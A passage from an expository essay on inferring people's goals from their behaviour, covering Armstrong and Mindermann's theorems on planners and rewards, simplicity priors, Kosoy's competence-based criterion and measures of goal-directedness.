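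Observers can also ask people for their reasons. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used language models to identify the reasons in people's own accounts of risky choices. These reasons implied the choice people actually made 95 per cent of the time, and gave a more parsimonious account than reasons inferred from choices alone. Asking could help with the coin toss, since "I'd hate to end up with nothing" and "it probably won't come up" suggest different explanations. It would help less at the canteen, where the man could truthfully say that the cake looked delicious whether or not he wished he had resisted it.

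The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare when choices conflict, without first identifying a true preference. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if, in every situation that counts, they never choose the other when both are available. The man at the canteen sometimes chooses cake and sometimes fruit, both at the counter and a day ahead, so the rule doesn't rank the two. Even if he always took cake at the counter and always ordered fruit in advance, the rule wouldn't rank them unless the canteen decided that one of those situations didn't count.

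Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to exclude choices a person made while misunderstanding the options. That would be reasonable if the man had mistaken one dish for another. But he knows what cake and fruit are in both situations, so the canteen would need some other reason to decide which of his choices should count.

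## Can the shortest planner and goal together be trusted?

Perhaps simplicity can provide that reason. The canteen could stop assuming anything about how the man plans, consider every possible pair of planner and goal, and discard the pairs that get his choices wrong. It could then trust the remaining pair with the shortest description. If that pair combined a steady preference for fruit with a tendency to take whatever is in front of him, the canteen would have reason to think that choosing the cake is a mistake.

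Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method fails no matter how much the observer knows about the man's behaviour. They prove that some useless explanations are always almost as short as the shortest one, and they conjecture that the explanation people would accept is not. Most of the dispute about their paper concerns the conjecture.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer fully knows the person's policy and surroundings, so further observation would add nothing. They also allow any planner, including one whose policies don't serve the reward. Their first theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore its input and always return π.

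Suppose the man at the canteen always takes cake at the counter and always orders fruit a day ahead. With two situations and two dishes, there are four possible policies. If each dish in each situation has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the man's policy. So if an observer starts by treating all pairs of planner and reward function as equally probable, all 81 reward functions will still be equally probable after the observer learns everything about his behaviour.

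When the observer knows the planner, observing the man in a second environment can rule out many goals. It can't do so here, because the policy already covers what he would do in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty in econometrics, where many combinations of a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about what will happen next lead a person to the same choices.

### Half of the worst possible loss

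Someone who wants to help the man could look for a course of action that is acceptable whatever his goal is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for machines that receive only a distorted version of their true reward. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If any distortion is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower is worthless and the sensor broken, or the shower is wonderful and some other reading is wrong.

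Their proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, a state with true reward R has 1 − R instead, and the distortion changes to match, so the robot sees the same signals and behaves the same way. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the robot's regrets in the two worlds are

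M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them must be at least half of that.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating the planner as the distortion, since behaviour is a distorted signal of the goal. A reviewer of an earlier draft of their paper saw little novelty in this step and advised them to concentrate on simplicity instead.

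Suppose a chef has to serve the man ten lunches, knowing only that he gets 1 from one of the two dishes and −1 from the other. If the chef always serves cake, the regret is either 0 or 20. If the chef serves each dish five times, the regret is 10 in both cases, and no menu guarantees less. An example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the same structure. An agent moves between two states, only one of which is valuable. In the worst case, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

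The theorem covers only the worst case and involves no probabilities. A chef who was 99 per cent sure that the man prefers fruit could serve it every day with an expected regret of only 0.2. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because allowing every distortion removes any connection between what the robot sees and what is true. They took the result as a reason to state assumptions about that connection.

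Similar "no free lunch" theorems apply to prediction and optimisation, and a preference for simplicity usually overcomes them. If every continuation of a sequence is equally likely, no forecasting method can beat guessing, but a forecaster who expects simple patterns can learn from the past. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference would work for planners and goals.

### Explanations that explain nothing

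They construct three degenerate pairs from the policy alone. The first combines a goal of zero with a planner that ignores the goal and follows π. The second combines the *greedy planner*, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward R_π of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The third uses the negative of the greedy planner, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given the goal −R_π, which penalises the man for everything he does, this planner also produces his behaviour.

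The table compares these with the present-bias explanation and its negative. The last two columns show what somebody who believed each explanation would want the man to eat.

| Planner | Reward | At the counter | Ordered ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward, follows π | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Takes the highest reward | 1 for what he does, 0 otherwise | Cake | Fruit |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 for what he does, 0 otherwise | Fruit | Cake |
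| Adds 0.61 to cake at the counter, then takes the highest | 0.2 for fruit, 0 for cake | Fruit | Fruit |
| Reverses every reward, then does the same | −0.2 for fruit, 0 for cake | Cake | Cake |

All five pairs predict exactly the same choices, and between them they recommend every possible menu.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R). A few basic operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one: applying the planner to the reward to get π, building a planner or a reward from π, and attaching a zero reward or the greedy planner. Another reverses the signs of both parts of a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting a pair into any degenerate one, or reversing its signs, never adds more than c bits to its length.

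Let m be the length of the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. Extend this program with instructions to apply its planner to its reward, to build the planner that always returns the resulting policy, and to attach a reward of zero. The longer program outputs the pair with the zero goal, and in a c-reasonable language that pair takes at most m + c bits. No compatible pair takes fewer than m, so

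m ≤ K(follow π, 0) ≤ m + c.

The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, with different instructions at the end.

Similarly, negating both p and R adds at most c bits, so K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. Negating them again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c. This holds for every compatible pair, including the correct one, so any account of what a person wants has an opposite account of about the same length.

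The definition excludes some contrived languages, such as one in which the correct pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. In that language, converting the correct pair into a degenerate one would add an enormous number of bits. What else makes a language reasonable is an open question.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask only that c be intuitively low and give no figure. In Python, a function that rewards the man for following his policy can be as short as `lambda s,a:pi(s)==a`. That is 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits per character, though a more compact encoding would need fewer. The reviewer quoted above wanted an upper bound on the constant in the earlier draft, because the number of pairs counted among the simplest grows exponentially with it.

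### Charging for running time

The degenerate pairs might be short but slow. The greedy planner finds the action with the highest reward by checking every action, and it runs π each time to see whether the action matches. It therefore runs π twice for two dishes and a hundred times for a hundred. Levin complexity counts only the logarithm of the running time, so the extra penalty would be 1 bit for two dishes and 6.6 bits for a hundred. If π takes a million steps, the extra penalty under the measure that adds the running time itself would be a million for two dishes and 99 million for a hundred.

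Armstrong and Mindermann respond in an appendix that the pair with the zero goal avoids this extra running time, because its planner runs π once and doesn't use the reward. For the other two degenerate pairs, they let the planner read the reward function's program as well as its outputs. The program for R_π contains the program for π in a standard wrapping. When the planner detects the wrapping, it runs π once and returns the answer. They only sketch this proof, and it requires a broader definition of a planner, but the pair with the zero goal alone shows that penalising running time doesn't eliminate degenerate explanations.

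Penalising only long goals favours the goal of zero, and penalising only long planners favours the greedy planner. An observer could instead require the planner and the goal to be of similar length. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as one in which a man acts from habit at the counter but wants to do whatever he does when he orders ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a mixture may not be the shortest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be shorter.

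A more promising repair is to require that the goal alone predict most of the person's actions, and to penalise a long goal more than a long planner. The zero goal then fails because it predicts nothing, and the reversed goals fail because they predict the opposite of what the person does. This leaves a short goal that matches the person's usual behaviour. If the man eats at the counter four days a week and orders ahead on one, an observer using this rule will conclude that his goal is cake. But the rule assumes that people usually do what they want, so the observer will also conclude that the daily smoker wants to smoke.

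### The part that is a conjecture

None of these theorems shows that the shortest pair is wrong. Even if the pair people would accept were the shortest, the degenerate pairs could be within c bits of it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add Conjecture 9, which states that in a reasonable language the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem, so they give three informal reasons for the conjecture.

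Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human irrationality is far more detailed than it feels. In a study by Dan Ariely and co-authors, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An acceptable planner has to specify how strong this *anchoring* effect is in each situation and for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People easily recognise irrationality and read social situations, but both abilities are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

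Their next reason is that judgements of rationality depend on the judge. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A planner-reward pair therefore contains information about the person who drew it up, as well as the information in the policy.

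They also point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for turning behaviour into an acceptable planner and goal, even though philosophers have debated rationality for thousands of years and economists have tried to read preferences directly from choices.

These reasons show that an acceptable pair is complex, but the conjecture compares it with the shortest pair, which may also be complex, since any program that reproduces everything a person would do is bound to be enormous. Judges draw the line between goals and mistakes in different places, but their disagreement doesn't show how many bits it takes to describe any one of those lines. The failure to find a short procedure is only weak evidence that none exists, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity and physicists have not found a complete theory of nature either.

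### When the shortest program contains the goal

Suppose a town has 10,000 street corners with four directions at each, and the woman always takes the quickest route to the bakery. Listing her direction at every corner takes 20,000 bits. A program that states "reach the bakery" and searches the map for the quickest route might take 2,000. The shortest way to generate her policy is then to apply a sensible planner to her actual goal. The degenerate pairs must also generate her policy, and the shortest way to do that is to include this same program and add instructions that discard the goal. The added instructions make them slightly longer than the sensible planner and actual goal together.

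This suggests a *sufficiency hypothesis* that the planner and goal people would accept are together also the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. This hypothesis is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

People seem to reason this way about each other. A man might say he cares about the poor but give little, give only when others are watching, and never check whether the money helps. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each failing, or he may care about looking generous. Both accounts fit, but the second explains his behaviour without excuses, and most observers would believe it.

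Armstrong's main argument against the hypothesis, in his essay *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their whole policy. A pair determines how much value the person loses in every situation, so it gives a full record of their mistakes. Under the degenerate pairs this record is trivial. The man never errs if his goal is zero or R_π, and he errs by the same amount at every step if his goal is −R_π. An acceptable pair implies a complicated record, so its program has to be long enough to generate both the behaviour and the mistakes.

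However, more information doesn't always require a longer program. A program that squares every number from one to a million specifies more than its output does, since many other programs would print the same list. But if it is the shortest program that prints the list, its length is exactly the list's complexity. The extra length needed to include the record of mistakes depends on how many bits it takes to get that record from the shortest program for the behaviour. Very few are needed if that program already applies a planner to a goal, but many could be needed if it is a collection of habits and reflexes.

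We can also treat this as a counting problem. Suppose n programs, none longer than the one for the acceptable pair, all generate the person's behaviour. Then log₂ n extra bits are enough to pick out the acceptable one. That is about 10 bits if n is a thousand, and 500 bits if n is 2⁵⁰⁰. Nobody knows how large n is for a human being, but no simple calculation on people's behaviour has ever produced a list of their mistakes, which is some evidence that n is large.

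The hypothesis is also doubtful because a human brain may not contain anything like a reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour could have dozens of interacting parts, and an observer would have to decide which to respect as goals and which to correct as errors. Even the canteen example has this problem. The program adds 0.61 to the value of cake at the counter, but nothing in the program identifies which values are the man's goal. If they are the values before the addition, he is biased, and if they are the values after it, his tastes change.

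A simplicity measure that ignores running time could favour a much stranger program. A universe with simple laws might eventually contain beings who write down a copy of this man's policy, and the shortest program for his behaviour might simulate that universe and read out the copy. Such a program would count as very complex under a measure like Levin's, which includes running time. This is a reason to prefer such a measure for finite minds, but the sufficiency hypothesis might still be false under it.

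### Laws and initial conditions

The proof behind the theorems also applies to physics. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the history of the universe, E, so that L(C) = E. One degenerate pair starts with an empty universe and has a law that lists E. Another starts with E and has a law that changes nothing. Both are within a few bits of the shortest pair. If that doesn't justify abandoning simplicity in physics, the theorems alone don't justify abandoning it when inferring goals.

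Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds that the degenerate rivals are harmless in physics. Its example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change the odds between this theory and general relativity, but that doesn't matter, because both make the same predictions. Observations can't change the odds between two goals that predict the same behaviour either, but a machine pursuing one would act very differently from a machine pursuing the other.

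A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the danger. If a person drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it, an observer should learn to treat the coffee drinking as a kind of mistake. But people who try heroin tend to want more of it, so an observer who defines mistakes differently could infer that everybody wants heroin and that those who have never tried it are in error.

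Physicists sometimes need the right division between laws and conditions, though. To work out what the tides would be if the Moon were twice as heavy, they change the conditions and keep the laws. A law that merely listed what happened would imply that the tides stay the same.

The analogy fails for a different reason. Physicists can watch the same laws operate on many starting conditions. When someone drops a ball from a new height, a law that only lists earlier drops gives no prediction. To test a planner in the same way, an observer would need to see the same person pursue several known goals. Rawat and Rust describe a case that comes close, in which a tennis player is serving and wants to win the game. An economist can treat that goal as known and estimate the player's beliefs from the choice of serves, given some assumptions about the form of those beliefs. In most of life the goal is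 unknown, and even a complete policy is only one output of the planner, produced from an input nobody has seen.

### Reversing the goal

Opposite goals can both be believable explanations of the same behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game while holding a very strong hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better.

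In practice, an observer could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts on what she knows to get what she wants. On that assumption, if she wanted money, she would fold whenever his hand was better. Under the full reversal (−p, −R), she wants to lose money and her planner always does the opposite of what would achieve that, so she folds at the same moments. Asking her would not help, because what she says is part of her policy, and the reversed planner also makes her say that she wants to win. The reversed Alice is very bad at getting what she wants, which would count against this explanation under the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to favour goals that a person serves competently, but length does not measure competence.

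A preference for simplicity does not always reject the reversed pair for having two unnecessary minus signs, because reversal can make the pair longer or shorter, depending on how the goal is written. Suppose the woman's goal gives −1 for every block she walks on her way to the bakery, and her planner picks the route with the maximum total. The reversed goal gives 1 per block, and the reversed planner picks the minimum. In code, "max" and "min" are equally long, but "-1" has one more character than "1", so at eight bits per character the reversed pair is 8 bits shorter. An observer who halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would think it 256 times as likely that she loves long walks and always fails to take them as that she dislikes walking and plans well. If her goal were instead a reward of 1 for reaching the bakery, with a discount for delay, reversing it would add a minus sign,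 and the same observer would favour the correct pair by 256 to one.

### From lengths to odds

These examples use a prior that gives each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the pair's length. Because every compatible pair predicts the behaviour perfectly, the likelihoods cancel, and the posterior odds in favour of the shorter of two pairs are 2 to the power of the difference in their lengths.

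The odds between two pairs within 10 bits of each other may therefore be as high as 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, in either direction. If c is 152, as in the Python example, the odds can reach about 6 × 10⁴⁵ to one. The prior depends on the difference in bits, not the proportion, so the odds can be this large even when the programs are a billion bits long.

The table shows four cases that are consistent with the theorems when c is 10. Each case assumes that the only candidates are the acceptable pair, its reversal and the three degenerate pairs. Lengths are in bits.

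| Acceptable pair | Its reversal | Each degenerate pair | Probability of the acceptable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | About 3 × 10⁻³¹ |

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that under a simplicity prior the posterior would favour degenerate solutions. That is correct in the last two rows and wrong in the first, which is the sufficiency hypothesis. If their conjecture is true, an acceptable pair is more than 10 bits above the minimum complexity and the degenerate pairs are far more probable, as in the last row. But the theorems alone allow all four rows, so they don't show that a simplicity prior gives the pairs equal probability, or which pair it favours.

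The first row also overstates the acceptable pair's probability, because a real observer would face far more than five candidates. If another 5,000 compatible pairs were each 10 bits longer than the acceptable one, the acceptable pair's probability would fall from 99.6 to about 17 per cent, although it would still be the shortest. A supporter of simplicity can answer that most of those rivals are the acceptable pair with a pointless addition, and that many of them recommend the same lunch. An observer who weighs all the pairs by their probabilities could still give good advice. Only the rivals that recommend a different lunch do harm, and nobody has counted them.

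Nobody can calculate which row describes a real person, either. Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day without comparing program lengths, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour.

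## Choosing the goals that the person serves most competently

People seem to assume that others are usually good at getting what they want. Suppose a man takes two buses and a ferry every Thursday and reaches the same chess club just before play begins. Very few ways of spending a Thursday end there, so his arrival would be a remarkable coincidence if he didn't want to go. "He wants to avoid the chess club" is about as short as "he wants to reach it", but it implies that he is very bad at getting what he wants. On this view, a good candidate for a person's goal is short, and their behaviour serves it better than chance would be likely to.

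### Charity and compression

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker points at a ferry and utters a word, the word may mean "ferry", or it may mean "whale" and the speaker has mistaken the ferry for one. Any meaning fits if the speaker has suitable false beliefs, just as any goal fits any behaviour with a suitable planner. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should choose the reading that makes the speaker mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards.

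David Lewis extended the problem to desires in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which rules out a planner that always defeats its own goal. Another is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have if we had lived his life. This counts against a goal such as "do exactly this", which hardly anyone has, but it also makes the observer likely to misread someone with unusual tastes.

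Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He argues that this is useful when it captures a pattern more briefly than a list of the details would. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases. For a thrown stone, Newton's laws do better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing how it reacts takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

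Armstrong and Mindermann proved that compression alone can't distinguish a goal from its reversal, because describing someone as pursuing a goal takes almost the same length as describing them as working against the reversed goal. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, therefore also counts how well the person's behaviour achieves each candidate goal.

### Scoring competence in bits

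The simplest version of her criterion appears in *PreDCA*, a written account of one of her talks, whose author warns that it may misrepresent her. It gives a goal U a probability proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does).

The numerator is the usual simplicity prior, with K(U) the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal. The denominator is small when few policies could match the person, so dividing by it rewards competence. Taking logarithms gives a score in bits:

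score(U) = log₂(1 / chance) − K(U),

where "chance" is the probability in the denominator. The observer never has to describe the planner, only how well its policy serves the goal.

Suppose a person's policy takes 500 bits to describe, and the probability of drawing a given policy at random is about 2^(−K) if it takes K bits, so simpler policies are more likely. The table compares a sensible 40-bit goal with its rivals.

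| Goal | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible goal | 40 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | +260 |
| Its negation | About 40 | Almost 1 | About −40 |
| Do exactly this | About 500 | About 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | About 0 |
| Do anything but this | About 500 | 1 | About −500 |
| Zero for everything | A few | 1 | Slightly below 0 |

Under this criterion, the sensible goal is 2³⁰⁰ times as probable as its negation and scores at least 260 bits higher than the goal of any degenerate pair. The goal "do exactly this" makes the person perfectly competent, but specifying it takes as many bits as that competence adds to its score. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table that is extremely good at being the exact table it is, a goal that would require a complete description of the table.

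When a person always satisfies a task specification, Kosoy's division by the probability of doing as well by chance makes the same comparison as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method, which credits a rule if random moves would seldom satisfy it. Kosoy's formula also covers goals that can be achieved to different degrees.

Her own statement of the formula is in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where it is one of several variants. There she scores the goal together with the person's beliefs M, and subtracts K(U, M), the length of both. Someone who walks to a café that has closed can then count as competent, given what they believed. The variant she slightly prefers replaces the chance with the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well:

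g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over every policy π′ that matches the person's own policy π by U, given M. This g can exceed the chance-based score but can't fall much below it, and nobody has settled whether the two always agree up to a constant. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel define the competence term on its own, for a goal that is already given, and recommend drawing the random policies by simplicity.

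Kosoy presents this as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, whom she reads as saying that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal. Their theorems still hold, but she rejects their measure of simplicity, under which a planner that achieves nothing is at least as simple as one that achieves a lot.

### What counts as a random policy

The scores depend heavily on drawing the random policies by simplicity. Suppose the observer instead treats the person's behaviour as 10,000 bits of action and considers every sequence equally likely. Only one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ matches the person's, so "do exactly this" scores 10,000 − 500 = 9,500. The sensible goal would score higher only if fewer than 2⁴⁶⁰ sequences served it at least as well as the person's did. It would not score higher if the behaviour contained 460 yes-or-no details that made no difference to the goal, such as which foot the person put forward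 first.

Drawing by simplicity has a different limitation, which is that it caps how high any goal can score. A program that searches all possible plans for the best one for U does at least as well as any human being. If the search routine takes c bits, the whole program takes about c + K(U). The chance of drawing a program that matches the person is then at least about 2^(−c − K(U)), so no goal can score much more than c. The +260 above therefore assumes that even the shortest such routine takes about 260 bits. Exhaustive search is hopelessly slow but short to write down, so the cap could be low enough for both a grandmaster and a good amateur to reach.

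Counting running time as part of complexity, as Levin complexity does, raises the upper limit. Kosoy expects to need a measure of this kind, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes replacing Kolmogorov complexity with one suited to agents with limited computing power. She hasn't found one she is satisfied with.

### Goals against reflexes

Kosoy's score is meant to identify the goal a person serves best. But the person might instead be following a habit, like the woman who passes the bakery because she did so yesterday. Orseau and colleagues include both kinds of explanation in one Bayesian calculation. A *device* maps what it has sensed and done to an action, and an *agent* acts to achieve a goal. They give devices and agents a prior probability of one half each and average over the members of each kind.

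In their test, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device responds to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. This makes 24 contexts, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules if each context always produces the same move. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best move towards it with some unknown probability. If a device makes the same move on all n visits to a context, that context contributes a factor of

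6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

If an agent makes T moves and each is the only best one, the probability is 1/(T + 1).

Suppose the triangle takes ten moves along the only shortest path to the red balloon, passing through each of five contexts twice and responding the same way both times. If the triangle is a device, the probability of this behaviour is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If it is an agent, the probability is at least 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.023, because the red balloon is one of the four goals. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore above 99.9 per cent.

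Now suppose the triangle walks five laps around the edge of an empty six-by-six room, always turning left at the wall. It visits four contexts 20 times each and four others five times each, and the walk has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ if the triangle is a device. Every lap ends where it began, so exactly half the moves take the triangle further from any given balloon. The walk's probability is therefore below 10⁻⁴⁵ if the triangle is an agent, so it is almost certainly a device.

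In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues also classified some systems as agents and others as not. Following Baker and colleagues, they allowed goals to change, and a system that changed its goal only rarely still counted as an agent. But the classification depends on which goals and reflexes the observer includes. If the list of goals had included "keep close to the wall", the triangle doing laps might have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition of agency relative to the observer.

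Including every computable device and goal doesn't remove the dependence. A device's program can contain a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. A prior that penalises running time makes such a device less probable, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the prior doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a prior of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The factor of 2 in the exponent is a judgement about how much to trust explanations that involve goals.

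### Sparse rewards and other measures

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sparsity instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. They compare three ways to generate a policy: choose one at random, choose a random reward function and solve for a nearly optimal policy, or do the same with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere. They measure a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under one method to its probability under a less goal-directed one. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from the more goal-directed of two equally common methods, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

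Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature for telling the two groups apart was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that pursued a reward stayed less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using feedback on one word fragment per text, on ten, or on all of them. On a second set of problems, a classifier applied to the models' internal activity correctly ordered the three kinds by how sparse their feedback had been. This shows that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, though sparse feedback is only loosely analogous to a sparse goal.

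Sparsity is also a doubtful substitute for shortness, since a short rule can give almost every state a nonzero reward.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on Dennett's idea more directly. It predicts what someone would do if they pursued a goal with some degree of reliability, then measures how much better that prediction fits their behaviour than random guessing does. For the man who took cake on 60 of 100 occasions, the goal of eating cake improves the prediction by about 0.03 bits per choice, out of a possible 1. For someone who smokes every day and could have refrained, the goal of smoking improves it by the full bit. The method also works when the observer doesn't know the goal.

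Competence is a poor guide when a person lacks the ability to succeed. The chess player may lose every game to the club's masters, but random moves would lose too, so his results are no evidence that he wants to win. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random and a negative score means worse than random. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, and examines the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

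Both papers measure how hard an agent is trying at a task that somebody has set, so the goal is already known. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't easily separate ability from effort, since the chess player may be weak and trying to win or strong and trying to lose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal mechanisms.

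### When people are good at doing what they regret

A person can be competent at something they would rather not do. Suppose the man at the canteen chooses 100 lunches at the counter and orders another 100 ahead. He always takes cake at the counter and always chooses fruit when he orders ahead. A random policy tosses a coin to choose between cake and fruit for each lunch.

| Goal | Chance that random choices do as well | Competence in bits |
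|---|---|---|
| Fruit every time | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Cake every time | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Cake at the counter, fruit ahead | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 200 |

The criterion selects the last goal because stating it doesn't take 199 more bits than stating the others. If he really wants fruit and gives in to temptation at the counter, the criterion treats his mistake as his goal. Drawing the random policies according to their simplicity avoids this error but still doesn't find the right answer. His policy is so short that a random policy would match it fairly often, so no goal can score much above zero.

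The criterion does no better with less routine behaviour. A smoker who wishes to quit may cross town at midnight to find an open shop, which is hard to do by chance and serves smoking very well. The same person may also throw away full packets and sign up for a clinic, and the criterion favours whichever of the two goals they pursue more effectively.

Kosoy doesn't think the evidence of human irrationality is a convincing objection. She suspects that much of the research wouldn't replicate. She also points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and change it when they learn about it, unless the mistake is too minor to be worth the effort. She thinks this suggests that such behaviour comes from noise or from limited computation and information. Her explanation fits someone who misjudges the odds of a coin toss and corrects himself after watching a hundred tosses, but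 it fits the smoker badly, because he keeps smoking even though he already knows it is a mistake.

This criterion can also mistake a by-product of a goal for the goal itself. Someone who runs ten kilometres every morning is also very good at wearing out running shoes. "Wear out running shoes" is a short goal, and most policies that serve it equally well involve a lot of running, so it scores about as well as "run every day". A friend who believed it was the runner's goal would never give the runner a more durable pair. To tell which goal the runner has, the friend would have to see what the runner does when the two conflict, for instance whether the runner buys hard-wearing shoes.

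Even perfect competence may leave the goal undetermined. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two computable goals, then near any possible course of events the goals differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. She has since marked this version of the conjecture as false, but suggested that others may be true. As a counterexample, any goal can be changed so that everything is worthless after some action the agent never takes, and the same policy will remain optimal.

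Goals can also differ over outcomes the agent cares about. Suppose a man wants the longest possible run of fruit lunches, starting today, and a run of k lunches is worth either 1 − 2^(−k) or 1 − 3^(−k). Eating fruit every day is best in both cases. But if he could exchange a certain run of one for a 60 per cent chance of a run of three, he would accept in the first case, where the gamble is worth 0.525 and the certain run 0.5, and refuse in the second, where the gamble is worth 0.58 and the certain run 0.67. Eating fruit every day is too simple a policy to earn a high score, so the example doesn't show whether complicated and highly competent behaviour would determine the goal more fully.

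Kosoy also points out that an observer can presumably infer a person's goal accurately only if the person is extremely good at achieving it, in which case they don't need help. If the person is less competent, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out any gain from pursuing it better. She proposes giving the helper an advantage, such as more options or a faster computer. That could help the chess player, who would welcome better moves if he wants to win. But the man at the canteen already knows how to get either dish, and a faster computer wouldn't let the helper work out which one to serve.

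## Starting from assumptions about how people plan

The helper needs a reason to trust one of the man's choices over the other. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a reason a *normative assumption*. It is an assumption about a person's goal or planner that no observation of behaviour could establish, but that lets an observer favour some planner-reward pairs over others. One example is "What he orders a day ahead shows what he wants". Another is "he wants whatever he chooses most often", which is roughly what an observer assumes by treating him as noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

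On this view, assumptions about human reasoning must rule out most candidate goals, and simplicity at most breaks ties among those that remain. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an algorithm to infer the rest from data.

### Attributing goals in order to help

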